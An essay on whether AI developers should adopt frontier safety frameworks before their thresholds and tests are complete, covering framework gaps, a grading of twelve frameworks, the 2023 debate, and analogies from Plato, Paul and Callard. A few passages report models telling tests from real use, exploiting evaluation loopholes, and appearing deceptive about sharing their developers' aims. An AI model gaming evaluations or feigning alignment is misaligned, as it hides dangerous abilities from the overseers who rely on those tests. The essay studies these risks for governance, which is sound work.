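# Adopting AI Safety Frameworks Before Their Criteria Are Complete

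## What a safety framework contains and what it can leave open

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do once a model has them. Frameworks cover severe harms from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, AI systems that automate AI research, and, in several frameworks, models that escape their developer's control. Bias, disinformation and faulty answers mostly fall under other policies. Most frameworks are voluntary, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the practice into law.

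A typical framework works through if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. The measure is usually a safeguard, such as filters against misuse or tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that developers use ability as a stand-in for risk. Past the threshold, they presume the risk is intolerable until safeguards bring it down. If the safeguards fall short, they stop training larger models or hold back the release.

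In 2023 ARC Evals, a testing organisation since renamed METR, outlined the idea of a safety framework. According to the Federation of American Scientists' early appraisal, *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals also helped Anthropic write the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including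 Mistral and Zhipu. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still puts the total at twelve.

The twelve documents differ more than their common name suggests. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so at most part of what follows applies to them.

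### One threshold, from test to decision

The threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the easiest to follow, because most developers have one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets it at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold concerns uplift, the difference the model makes to a person who would otherwise fail, so reciting textbook microbiology is not enough to cross it.

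Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean letting students build a weapon, so developers use substitutes. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how much access to the model helped novices, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks. Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI promised in its first framework to fine-tune its models for dangerous abilities before testing them, so that it would be testing the worst case it knew of. These tests produce scores and expert impressions, and somebody then has to decide whether they show that the model can "significantly help".

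If they do, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, one of a series of numbered tiers of safeguards that Anthropic modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In the first RSP, ASL-2 was the tier for the models of the day. It included publishing a description of each model, keeping a channel for vulnerability reports and enforcing an acceptable use policy. ASL-3 added stricter measures, including limits on who may see the training techniques. Today the ASL-3 protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), controlled exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and security measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic no longer builds the whole policy on numbered levels, but it still calls these protections ASL-3.

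In the last step, particular people make a decision. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025, staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, received the reports. Developers can also release a model with additional safeguards, so the choice is rarely a plain yes or no. According to Bengio and colleagues, several did this with new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

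Other developers set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI has two. A model that can give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats reaches the High threshold and needs safeguards before release. A model that can, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat reaches the Critical threshold and needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Microsoft separates help for people with some scientific education from help for low-skilled people and treats the latter as more serious. Meta counts only what a model would "uniquely enable", so its threshold depends on what other tools are already available. The same model could therefore cross one developer's threshold but not another's.

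### Five kinds of gap

A developer may have written less than is needed at any of these steps. From here on, an "unfinished framework" means one with at least one criterion that is missing, is vague or has no test.

The most obvious gap in a framework is an unfinished top level. In its October 2024 RSP, Anthropic was still "working on defining any further Capability Thresholds" that would call for ASL-4, a tier it had promised in 2023 to define in time (quoted in Pistillo). G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, detailed its safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not for the fourth. Both companies left open the level that covers the most dangerous models, with which developers have the least experience.

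A framework can also define a level using a vague term. The first RSP set ASL-3 at the point where access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", and OpenAI's first framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance". The Federation of American Scientists objected that reasonable people would differ on what either phrase covers. Pistillo cites a usable test from the British government, which is that thresholds should be such that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. OpenAI's later wording fixes the baseline by measuring the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, but the help must still be "meaningful", and the definition doesn't specify how much help that requires. Later versions can also be vaguer than earlier ones. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework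 tied its weapons threshold to, among other things, help with dual-use scientific protocols, while the third refers to "uplift in reference scenarios".

A threshold without a test is a different defect, because the developer may know what would count as reaching it but be unable to detect when a model does. Magic, a company that builds coding models, named four threats, gave what it called illustrative capability levels for them, and committed to developing detailed evaluations before deploying frontier coding models. In its first RSP, Anthropic used specific tasks to test for autonomy but warned that the work on misuse tests would be hard and would need iteration. Tests that were once adequate may also stop being so, leaving a threshold untested even though its wording has not changed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes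 in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

The least noticed gap is that a developer can list its safeguards without saying how well they must work. None of the twelve developers has published a figure for this, such as the highest share of attempts to bypass its filters that it would allow to succeed. Meta requires its safeguards to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it does not define. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. Anyone can check that standard, but it only compares a safeguard with an earlier one and leaves open whether either is good enough for the danger. Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but concedes in the same document that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

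The remaining gap is the lack of a rule for changing the document. In January 2025, Pistillo reported the complaint that frameworks had no clear mechanism for regular updates. By the end of that year, METR found some policy on updates in all twelve frameworks, so the complaint no longer holds in that form. But a schedule for updates is a weak constraint if the developer can change anything without giving a reason. xAI's 2025 revision is the clearest case. Between the February draft and the final August version, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to outside testing of safeguards. It also removed specific capability thresholds, which its model Grok 4, released in July, exceeded on tests of cyberattack skills. xAI did not publish its reasons. Anthropic changes its framework more often than any other developer (nine versions since 2023, by the count in METR's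 *Published company policies*), but it keeps a public changelog, so outsiders can at least see what it has changed.

Developers have a case for some of this looseness. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds leave room to adapt while understanding of these risks is still developing. The Federation of American Scientists criticized vague terms but also saw a danger in precise numbers that soon become obsolete, because a developer might simply check against them and stop using its judgement. Its concern about vagueness was that safeguards take money and time, so a developer that must interpret its own loose wording has a reason to choose the least demanding interpretation.

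### How the published frameworks score

Four researchers have graded all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from a scheme that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a moderately detailed treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total.

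| Group of criteria | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks: tolerances, thresholds, required safeguards | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks: safeguards and monitoring | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides, who checks | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8–34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The graders' organisation had helped write G42's framework. Meta came next with 21%, then Google DeepMind with 20%, and Cohere came last.

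All twelve developers scored zero on three criteria. None states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None justifies departing from the levels of risk that other industries tolerate. None promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Nine developers also scored zero on having a process for discovering kinds of risk not yet on their lists, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

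A clear policy of halting development when the required safeguards are not in place gives an if-then commitment its force, but it makes up only about 3% of these totals (20% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of one quarter of the grade). A developer could therefore drop that policy with little effect on its ranking. The criteria on a company's risk culture together account for 2.5%.

For the last column of the table, the graders combined the best score that any developer had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best passages from every framework would score 54%, three times the median. Much of what the typical framework lacks therefore already exists in another developer's framework, especially in governance, where banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to separate the people who assess a risk from the people who profit from it. Immature science doesn't excuse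 a developer for having no risk committee. In risk analysis, even the composite company would score only 39%, and the graders suspect that the necessary methods may not exist yet. However, no developer has promised to leave outside evaluators alone, even though that promise requires no new science.

A low score means that an outsider who reads the framework cannot tell what the developer will do, or cannot check afterwards whether it did so, which is a serious fault in a public commitment. It does not show that the developer is careless, because the graders read only the frameworks and did not consider anything the companies do without having promised it. A company can also do less than it promised. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the customary report. A high score would not show that a model is safe either, because the graders checked whether a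 threshold was present and clear, and a developer can set a clear threshold in the wrong place. The graders also used a deliberately ambitious benchmark, and they graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, provides a partial check through broader gradings, in which outside reviewers judge companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the reviewers found the same central fault, a lack of measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards, but ranked the companies somewhat differently, with Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. I would expect rankings to change with the evidence graders consider, but two exercises using such different evidence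 agree on the thresholds, so the finding is hard to attribute to either one's method.

Some of these gaps are omissions that a developer can fix by copying a competitor or by stating something it would rather leave out. Others are harder to fix. Anthropic has adopted its current framework even though it states there that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be needed. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments that also applies here. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. A developer that adopts an unfinished framework does more than act early, because it also makes a promise, and people ordinarily know what they are promising. The developer therefore needs to justify committing to a standard whose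 content it cannot yet state.

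## Deciding whether to adopt now or wait for complete criteria

Whether a developer should commit to an unfinished framework depends partly on what it would do otherwise. It could keep building models and publish a framework once the science has matured, or it could stop building until then. It could also start from the risk management that nuclear plants and medical device makers already use, and work out the AI-specific parts as it goes. Researchers and writers argued over these options in the autumn of 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first RSP, and enough has happened since to check some of their predictions.

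The advocates of adopting early included ARC Evals, Evan Hubinger and Holden Karnofsky. Hubinger, who had helped draft the RSP, disclosed that he worked at Anthropic as a researcher. Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had helped develop the idea and disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. The critics included Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. All of them thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and none claimed that the first RSP was enough to contain it.

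### The case for adopting early

ARC Evals argued that a company that only promises to be careful cannot know which protective work to do first. Once it names a dangerous ability and the safeguard that ability requires, it has something to plan for. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains that a developer that expects the ability in a certain number of years can work backwards to how many people its security and misuse teams need now. Anthropic reported that its own security and misuse teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

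A commitment also puts pressure on the company that makes it. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) expected that a developer unable to meet its own requirements would have to stop scaling and move people and money into solving the safety problem. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its policy after two and a half years, reports a milder effect. Having to comply with ASL-3 led it to build better classifiers, which it deployed in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and it describes no case in which the policy stopped a training run, so Hubinger's stronger claim is still untested. The pressure can also be counterproductive. GovAI explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

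The advocates hoped most of all that voluntary frameworks would become law. Companies could quickly try tests and safeguards, learn which worked, and give legislators something better than a first guess. Hubinger added that governments deal well with industries in which most firms have accepted a standard and a few have not. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more companies would publish commitments within one or two years, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could perhaps act after about two years.

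Much of the early part of the prediction has come true. Three leading companies had published frameworks when Karnofsky wrote, and twelve had by the end of 2025. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks, and Anthropic credits the voluntary ones with helping to shape those rules. Audits are behind schedule, and Anthropic was still piloting outside review in February 2026. Hubinger's plan also needed governments to block developers from scaling until they passed set tests, which is much stricter than requiring them to publish frameworks.

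Hubinger wanted companies to commit early, even where they had nothing to write yet. He thought careful engineers could already test reliably what a model could do if it tried. Nobody knew how to test what a model capable of taking control from humans would actually try to do, so he asked for "an explicitly empty hole" in each framework, which researchers would fill once they understood the inner workings of models well enough. He didn't want to wait because companies and governments give up future value more readily than present value. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) argued that a coalition could include people who consider the danger remote. They can accept a promise to pause under certain conditions because they don't expect those conditions to arise, and once they have agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, everyone can debate which ones.

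However, a company's promise is weak evidence of what it will do later if keeping the promise requires no sacrifice yet. A commenter under Hubinger's post predicted that a company that postponed defining its higher levels would be tempted to choose the strictest requirements it could meet while continuing to scale, whether or not they were sufficient for safety. As the higher levels came closer, Anthropic did see that it could define ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy. Contrary to the commenter's prediction, it declined to do so, on the grounds that this would defeat the purpose of the policy, and restructured the policy instead.

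Later experience has not supported Hubinger's confidence in capability tests. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected, and says that the science of evaluation often cannot show whether a model has crossed one. The gap Hubinger identified was real, but the capability tests, which he thought researchers had already worked out, were incomplete too.

### Starting from established risk management

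Campos thought the whole design was wrong. In other hazardous industries, a company first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. Then it searches systematically for threats, estimates the risk from each, reduces those that exceed its tolerance, keeps monitoring them, and reports to the people who bear the risk. He noted that American regulators require a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. The first RSP, by contrast, described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. Campos objected that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if it happened anyway, nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. Mowshowitz agreed and wanted companies to write down their expected probabilities of failure in advance.

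Karnofsky (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. Nuclear assessors study only accidents that could damage the reactor core, and drug regulators look at effects on health indicators chosen beforehand. A developer worried about biological weapons has to ask which actors a model could help, with which weapons, and by how much, for models that do not exist yet. It has no past incidents from which to calculate a frequency. Good answers may be impossible until a dangerous model exists, and mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky therefore thinks critics are comparing early frameworks with something that isn't available. Without rough commitments, most companies would probably put off managing the risk until it was clearer.

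Campos had partly anticipated this. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers estimated the chances of accidents they had never seen and poorly understood, and they improved with practice. He believed in learning by doing as much as Karnofsky did, but he wanted developers to practise estimating probabilities as well as testing for capabilities.

Karnofsky explains why a developer cannot estimate its risk well, but not why it cannot say how much risk it would accept. A risk tolerance is a decision, and a developer can make it before it can measure its risk. If the developer publishes its tolerance, outsiders can at least compare later estimates with it. No developer had stated a tolerance as a probability and a severity by the end of 2025, so this objection still stands. Companies may also keep quiet because even a 1% chance of catastrophe would look alarming in print.

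Adopting a standard such as ISO 31000, the general risk management standard Campos used for comparison, would not have supplied the missing tests. A developer following it would have faced the same uncertainty about what its models can do when it tried to estimate the risk from biological weapons. Campos said that the existing standards needed a great deal of work before they would suit AI, and that much of what Anthropic and ARC Evals had written belonged inside a proper risk management process. The two approaches are therefore compatible, and a developer that adopts an unfinished framework can add a risk tolerance and a systematic search for new risks with little extra work.

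### False reassurance

The most serious objection was that a weak framework could be worse than none, because people might take it for a strong one. Campos complained that the phrase "responsible scaling" assumes that a company can scale responsibly before it has run the tests that would show whether it can. He expected companies to lobby for weaker frameworks and policymakers to accept them, because outsiders have trouble judging the details that separate weak frameworks from strong ones. Mowshowitz was more welcoming, and said he would have applauded the RSP as a first step if Anthropic had also insisted publicly that much more was necessary. But he feared that governments would conclude that industry had already done something reasonable.

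Karnofsky replied in 2023 that the risk of voluntary frameworks displacing better rules was fairly low. If there is strong political support for rules stricter than the companies want, he argued, politicians will treat the frameworks as a minimum. If there isn't, it helps that industry standards at least include conditions for pausing. He also said that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies impose on themselves.

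In his reply, he treats political support as independent of what the companies say. The critics thought respected organisations were influencing it. Another commenter under Hubinger's post wrote that a moratorium becomes less realistic the more such organisations call it unrealistic. A case between Karnofsky's two is also possible, in which legislators have limited interest in AI and give it to whatever proposal is ready. A framework already written by companies would then have a large advantage. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked with ARC Evals, supported the frameworks because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely.

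The new laws on publishing frameworks fit both Karnofsky's expectation that voluntary standards would set a minimum and Campos's fear that governments would simply adopt what industry had written, so it is hard to say who was right. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that American federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level. If there was never much support for stronger rules, the frameworks had little to displace, but they may have displaced a good deal if the companies' reassuring tone helped to keep support low. In the discussion under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), one participant recalled more appetite in government for direct limits on AI than for conditional rules, while another had seen roughly none.

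Some participants there changed their minds. One told a critic of the 2023 strategy that the critic's view had held up better than their own. Another, who had defended the strategy, said it had always depended on frameworks becoming regulation and that people should now put less weight on it.

The critics have stronger evidence of a more direct kind of false reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), notes that the new version abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky supported the change because he had come to see specific commitments as a mistake. People who had relied on the promise to pause were relying on something Anthropic could withdraw, and it was withdrawn. It is less clear how much harm this caused. In the same discussion, one participant wrote that people had chosen careers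 because of that promise, and another replied that they had seen few specific examples.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these disagreements affect the decision. Let p be the chance that the danger arrives before the criteria are complete, L the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, and r the share of that loss that an unfinished framework would prevent. Running the framework costs c. With probability q it reassures people falsely, which does damage D. Adopting is then better than waiting if

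p × r × L > c + q × D

These numbers are invented and have no particular unit. Suppose p is 0.3, r is 0.2, L is 100, c is 2, q is 0.1 and D is 30. The expected gain from adopting is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, and the expected loss is 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5, so the developer should adopt. If q is 0.2 instead, the loss rises to 8 and the developer should wait. The decision changes when q passes about 0.13, and nobody could measure q precisely enough to tell 0.13 from 0.1. The table keeps p, L and c fixed and changes the other values.

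| Invented case | r | q | D | Benefit | Cost | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| False reassurance twice as likely | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 8 | No |
| Twice as likely but half as damaging | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Framework prevents half as much | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 5 | No |

One might expect the dispute to be about p, with the people who are more afraid wanting to adopt sooner. The formula suggests otherwise once D is made more precise. Suppose that false reassurance does damage only by preventing a stronger rule, and that the stronger rule would have avoided a share s of the loss. Then D equals p × s × L, and dividing both sides by p × L gives

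r > c / (p × L) + q × s

A higher p now makes the running cost matter less but leaves the rest of the comparison unchanged. For people who already think a great danger may be close, the running cost is comparatively small, and the question is roughly whether the framework prevents more than it can be expected to displace (r > q × s). The starting value of 30 for D assumes that a stronger rule would have prevented the entire loss, which already favors the critics' case. D could still be higher if the false reassurance outlasted the period in question.

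This matches the debate. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on the current path, and said he would choose a global pause if everyone shared his views. His critics reached a different conclusion because they estimated r, q and D differently, not because they were more worried about this risk. They thought r was lower. Mowshowitz, for instance, argued that the RSP dealt mainly with theft and release, whereas a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous during training and testing. They thought q was higher because of how the companies talked, and D was higher because they believed better rules were attainable.

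D does depend on timing in one respect, which is whether governments will get another chance to correct a poor law. A defender of the frameworks told Campos that his position made sense only if AI advanced too fast for them ever to get one. The defender expected further chances to follow quickly as AI became more important to the economy. If so, false reassurance delays better regulation by a few years and D is moderate, but if no further chance comes, the loss is permanent.

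People who think the danger is remote can also favour adopting a framework now, because most of the cost arises only if a model reaches the threshold, which they do not expect. Until then, they pay for the tests but not for the expensive safeguards.

None of these values can be taken directly from the record. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that c was moderate for that level, but it is little guide to higher ones. The calculation is more useful for showing a developer where to put its effort. In the example, halving q from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth 3, which is more than the cost of running the framework, and the developer has some control over q. Campos suggested calling such documents voluntary safety commitments, stating at the start that nobody has shown them to be sufficient, and pointing readers to the measures that would be. Anthropic's RSP now comes close to the last suggestion,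 since version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do.

A company should also check that it has counted the public's losses as well as its own. It bears c itself, but the public bears most of L and D. A company that considers only its own losses and reputation will tend to leave out D and adopt a weak framework too readily.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

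A developer that waits can still adopt later, when it may know more, but the calculation treats the choice as final. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. This benefit is largest when useful information will arrive soon and adopting now would be hard to undo.

If q in the invented example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2, adopting now is worth −0.5 on average, because it is worth 1 in the first case and −2 in the second. A developer that could learn q first would adopt only if q were 0.1, and would gain 0.5 on average if the delay didn't reduce the framework's benefit. But the danger might arrive during the delay, which would leave the framework less to prevent. If the benefit falls from 6 to 5, adopting gains nothing even when q is 0.1, so waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns q before then.

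The choice also depends on which decision is harder to reverse. A company can revise a published framework as often as it likes. Karnofsky points out that governments face a new political fight each time they change a law, and that even an agency with the power to write rules is hard to abolish. Keeping options open therefore favours early adoption by companies and waiting longer before writing detailed criteria into law. Karnofsky suggests that legislators could meanwhile require high-level features such as outside audits and leave the details to the companies. However, if a framework falsely reassures legislators and they decline to pass a law, revising the framework later does not reverse their decision.

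Developers can learn some of what they lack without adopting a framework. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment in which a human expert plays a future AI model. One group of novices can consult the expert over chat while working on laboratory tasks, and another group works without help. Comparing the groups shows which steps are hardest and where expert advice makes the most difference, and researchers can turn the transcripts into quick tests for real models. The experiment doesn't require a dangerous model. A developer that funded such work while waiting would be using the time well.

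Other things became apparent only when a company applied its own criteria. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A committee writing criteria in advance could have guessed that tests would be imperfect, but it would have struggled to guess that the better tests would take longer than the interval between models. That delay affects what kind of threshold is worth writing.

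Anthropic could have run the same tests without promising anything, but it could then have left an ambiguous result unresolved. A company with a threshold has to decide whether such a result counts, and in deciding it discovers what the threshold failed to specify. It must also have safeguards ready in case the result does count, which is how Anthropic learned that ASL-3 was feasible. The company loses this advantage if it avoids the decision, and the incentive GovAI describes would encourage it to do so.

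Waiting can also make criteria worse. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines what a cautious developer would have written in 2020. One condition might have been to pause if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developer's aims. Models have since done this or come close, and the post concludes that developers should now honour the commitments they would have made. The argument has an obvious weakness, since such a list is easy to write in hindsight, but it identifies a real drawback of waiting. People get used to each new ability as it arrives, so developers who write criteria later have more evidence but may no longer find it alarming.

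Karnofsky recommends judging early frameworks less by their rigour than by how often companies revise them and whether companies list their open questions and eventually resolve them. Anthropic now revises its framework more often. Its second version came thirteen months after the first, but it released five new versions between February and July 2026. Its record on resolving open questions is weaker, as its higher safety levels were still largely undefined in February 2026. Frequent revision counts as learning only if later versions serve the framework's purpose better, and a developer that cannot yet state the complete criteria needs some other way to judge that.

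## Testing whether there is reason to pursue a standard one does not yet understand

A developer that promises to complete its framework promises to look for something it cannot yet describe. In Plato's *Meno*, the title character argues that nobody can do this. The philosopher Agnes Callard restates his puzzle in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). In her version, people can't inquire into what they don't know, because they wouldn't know how to start, and they have no reason to inquire into what they already know. In Plato's text, Meno adds that someone who stumbled on the answer couldn't recognise it.

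Socrates responds to Meno with a story about souls that acquired their knowledge before birth, so that learning is a kind of remembering. In Callard's retelling, he then admits that he can't vouch for the story and insists only that people will be better and braver if they inquire. That claim gives Meno a motive for searching, but it doesn't explain how a search could be rational for someone who can't say what she is looking for.

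Many searches avoid the puzzle because the searcher can describe what she is looking for. A detective doesn't know who committed the murder, but she knows what would make someone the murderer, so she knows where to start and when to stop. A developer asking whether a model can help a novice produce a pathogen is in roughly the same position. The puzzle is more serious when the searcher lacks such a description, as a developer might when asking how much help is too much.

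### Choices that nobody can value beforehand

In her book *Transformative Experience*, the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem about decisions. According to decision theory, people should estimate the value of each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, argues that people cannot estimate these values for some of the largest choices in life.

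Paul's leading example is an offer from Dracula to become a vampire. A woman considering it can tour castles in Romania and question his followers, who all recommend accepting, but she can't learn what being a vampire is like without becoming one. Becoming one will also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative only if it both teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise and changes her core preferences. Other people's testimony is of limited help, partly because the bite may have distorted the desires of the vampires who recommend it.

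Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Prospective parents can read the research and ask their friends, but Paul argues that they lack the information they need if their decision depends on what life with their own child would be like. A review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "the argument from radical ignorance". It also quotes Paul's view that the problem is "doubly serious", because a parent may value the outcome quite differently than they did when making the choice.

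A standard reply treats the ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose a woman values her present life at 5, and thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Its expected value is 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, so on this view she should have a child. If she has some basis for the percentages, she doesn't need to know what parenthood is like. However, the calculation doesn't settle whether she should use her present values or the ones she would have as a parent. She might now rate a sleepless, housebound year at 2 and expect to rate it at 8 once she is a parent. She isn't uncertain about either figure, so assigning probabilities doesn't help her choose between them.

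Paul's own solution is for the woman to ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become, instead of guessing how much she would enjoy it. People may reasonably have a child partly to make that discovery, but a company could hardly defend releasing a dangerous model by saying it wanted to find out what would happen.

The part of Paul's problem about changing preferences applies to a developer. Much of the rest doesn't, because a developer isn't choosing an experience, and nobody has to live through a pandemic to know that causing one would be terrible. Sebo and Paul (2019), who extend the problem to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), ask whether rational people should follow only their preferences at the time of the choice or also defer to those they expect to have later. A developer that leaves a threshold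 for its future staff to define has chosen to defer. By then the company may have an almost finished model and investors waiting for it. The staff could be better informed than the people who wrote the framework, or they could just be less strict.

### Callard's account of aspiration

According to the review of *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Paul still assumes that a person decides to be changed and that the change then takes its own course. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes coming to value something new as a long process of learning that the person carries out herself, which she calls "aspiration".

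In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard argues against two simpler explanations of how people come by their values. If a person's values came entirely from other people and events, it would be hard to explain why acquiring one so often feels like work. But people can't simply decide on their values either. Callard could not have decided to become a philosopher when she started out, because she didn't really know what a philosopher was, and by the time she knew, she already was one.

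It is hard to say what reason a person has to pursue a standard she does not yet understand, because valuing something takes more than believing it is valuable. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) adapts four conditions for valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A person who values opera believes that it is good, responds to it emotionally, treats it as giving her reasons to act, and considers all these responses warranted. Callard's mother values opera in this way and would travel to Bayreuth at great expense to hear it. Callard merely believes that opera is valuable, and her friends would be mystified if she made the trip. Her belief gives her little reason to spend years learning to love opera. Loving it would give her plenty of reason, but she would have to do the work before she loved it.

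Some changes in a person avoid this difficulty. Callard gave up vegetarianism after visiting relatives in Hungary, where refusing the food conflicted with her idea of being a good guest. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what she would gain. Callard calls this self-cultivation. By contrast, when she started a doctorate in classics, she could have given only a vague answer about what she wanted from it, something about a fulfilling life. She saw enough good in the life of a classicist to want to learn more, and she set about learning to like it. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see the value of the work as she did it, although her career as a classicist was brief.

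Callard says she had a proleptic reason for doing all this ("prolepsis" is an old word for anticipation). She told Marshall that a proleptic reason is "an acknowledgedly defective variant of a more standard reason". In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she adds that people who act on such a reason know they don't properly appreciate the value and feel the need to improve.

Callard's main example is a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names the two students Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she also hopes to learn to value music for its own sake. An observer might not be able to tell them apart until someone offered them a way to get the grade without learning to appreciate anything, which Brad would take and Jane would not.

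Callard says that Jane's reason has two faces. The proximate face is what already appeals to her, such as the grade or the wish to seem cultured. The distal face is the value of music as she will understand it if she succeeds. If Jane cited only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason, and if she cited only the value of music, she would be claiming a love of it that she doesn't yet have.

Callard uses "ambition" to mean pursuing a large goal whose value one already grasps. Someone who wants to make a million dollars, and knows just what she wants from it, is ambitious in this sense. Ambition can become aspiration when someone who thought he understood a career discovers how much he has to learn about it. The reverse can also happen, when someone fully grasps a value before she can achieve it.

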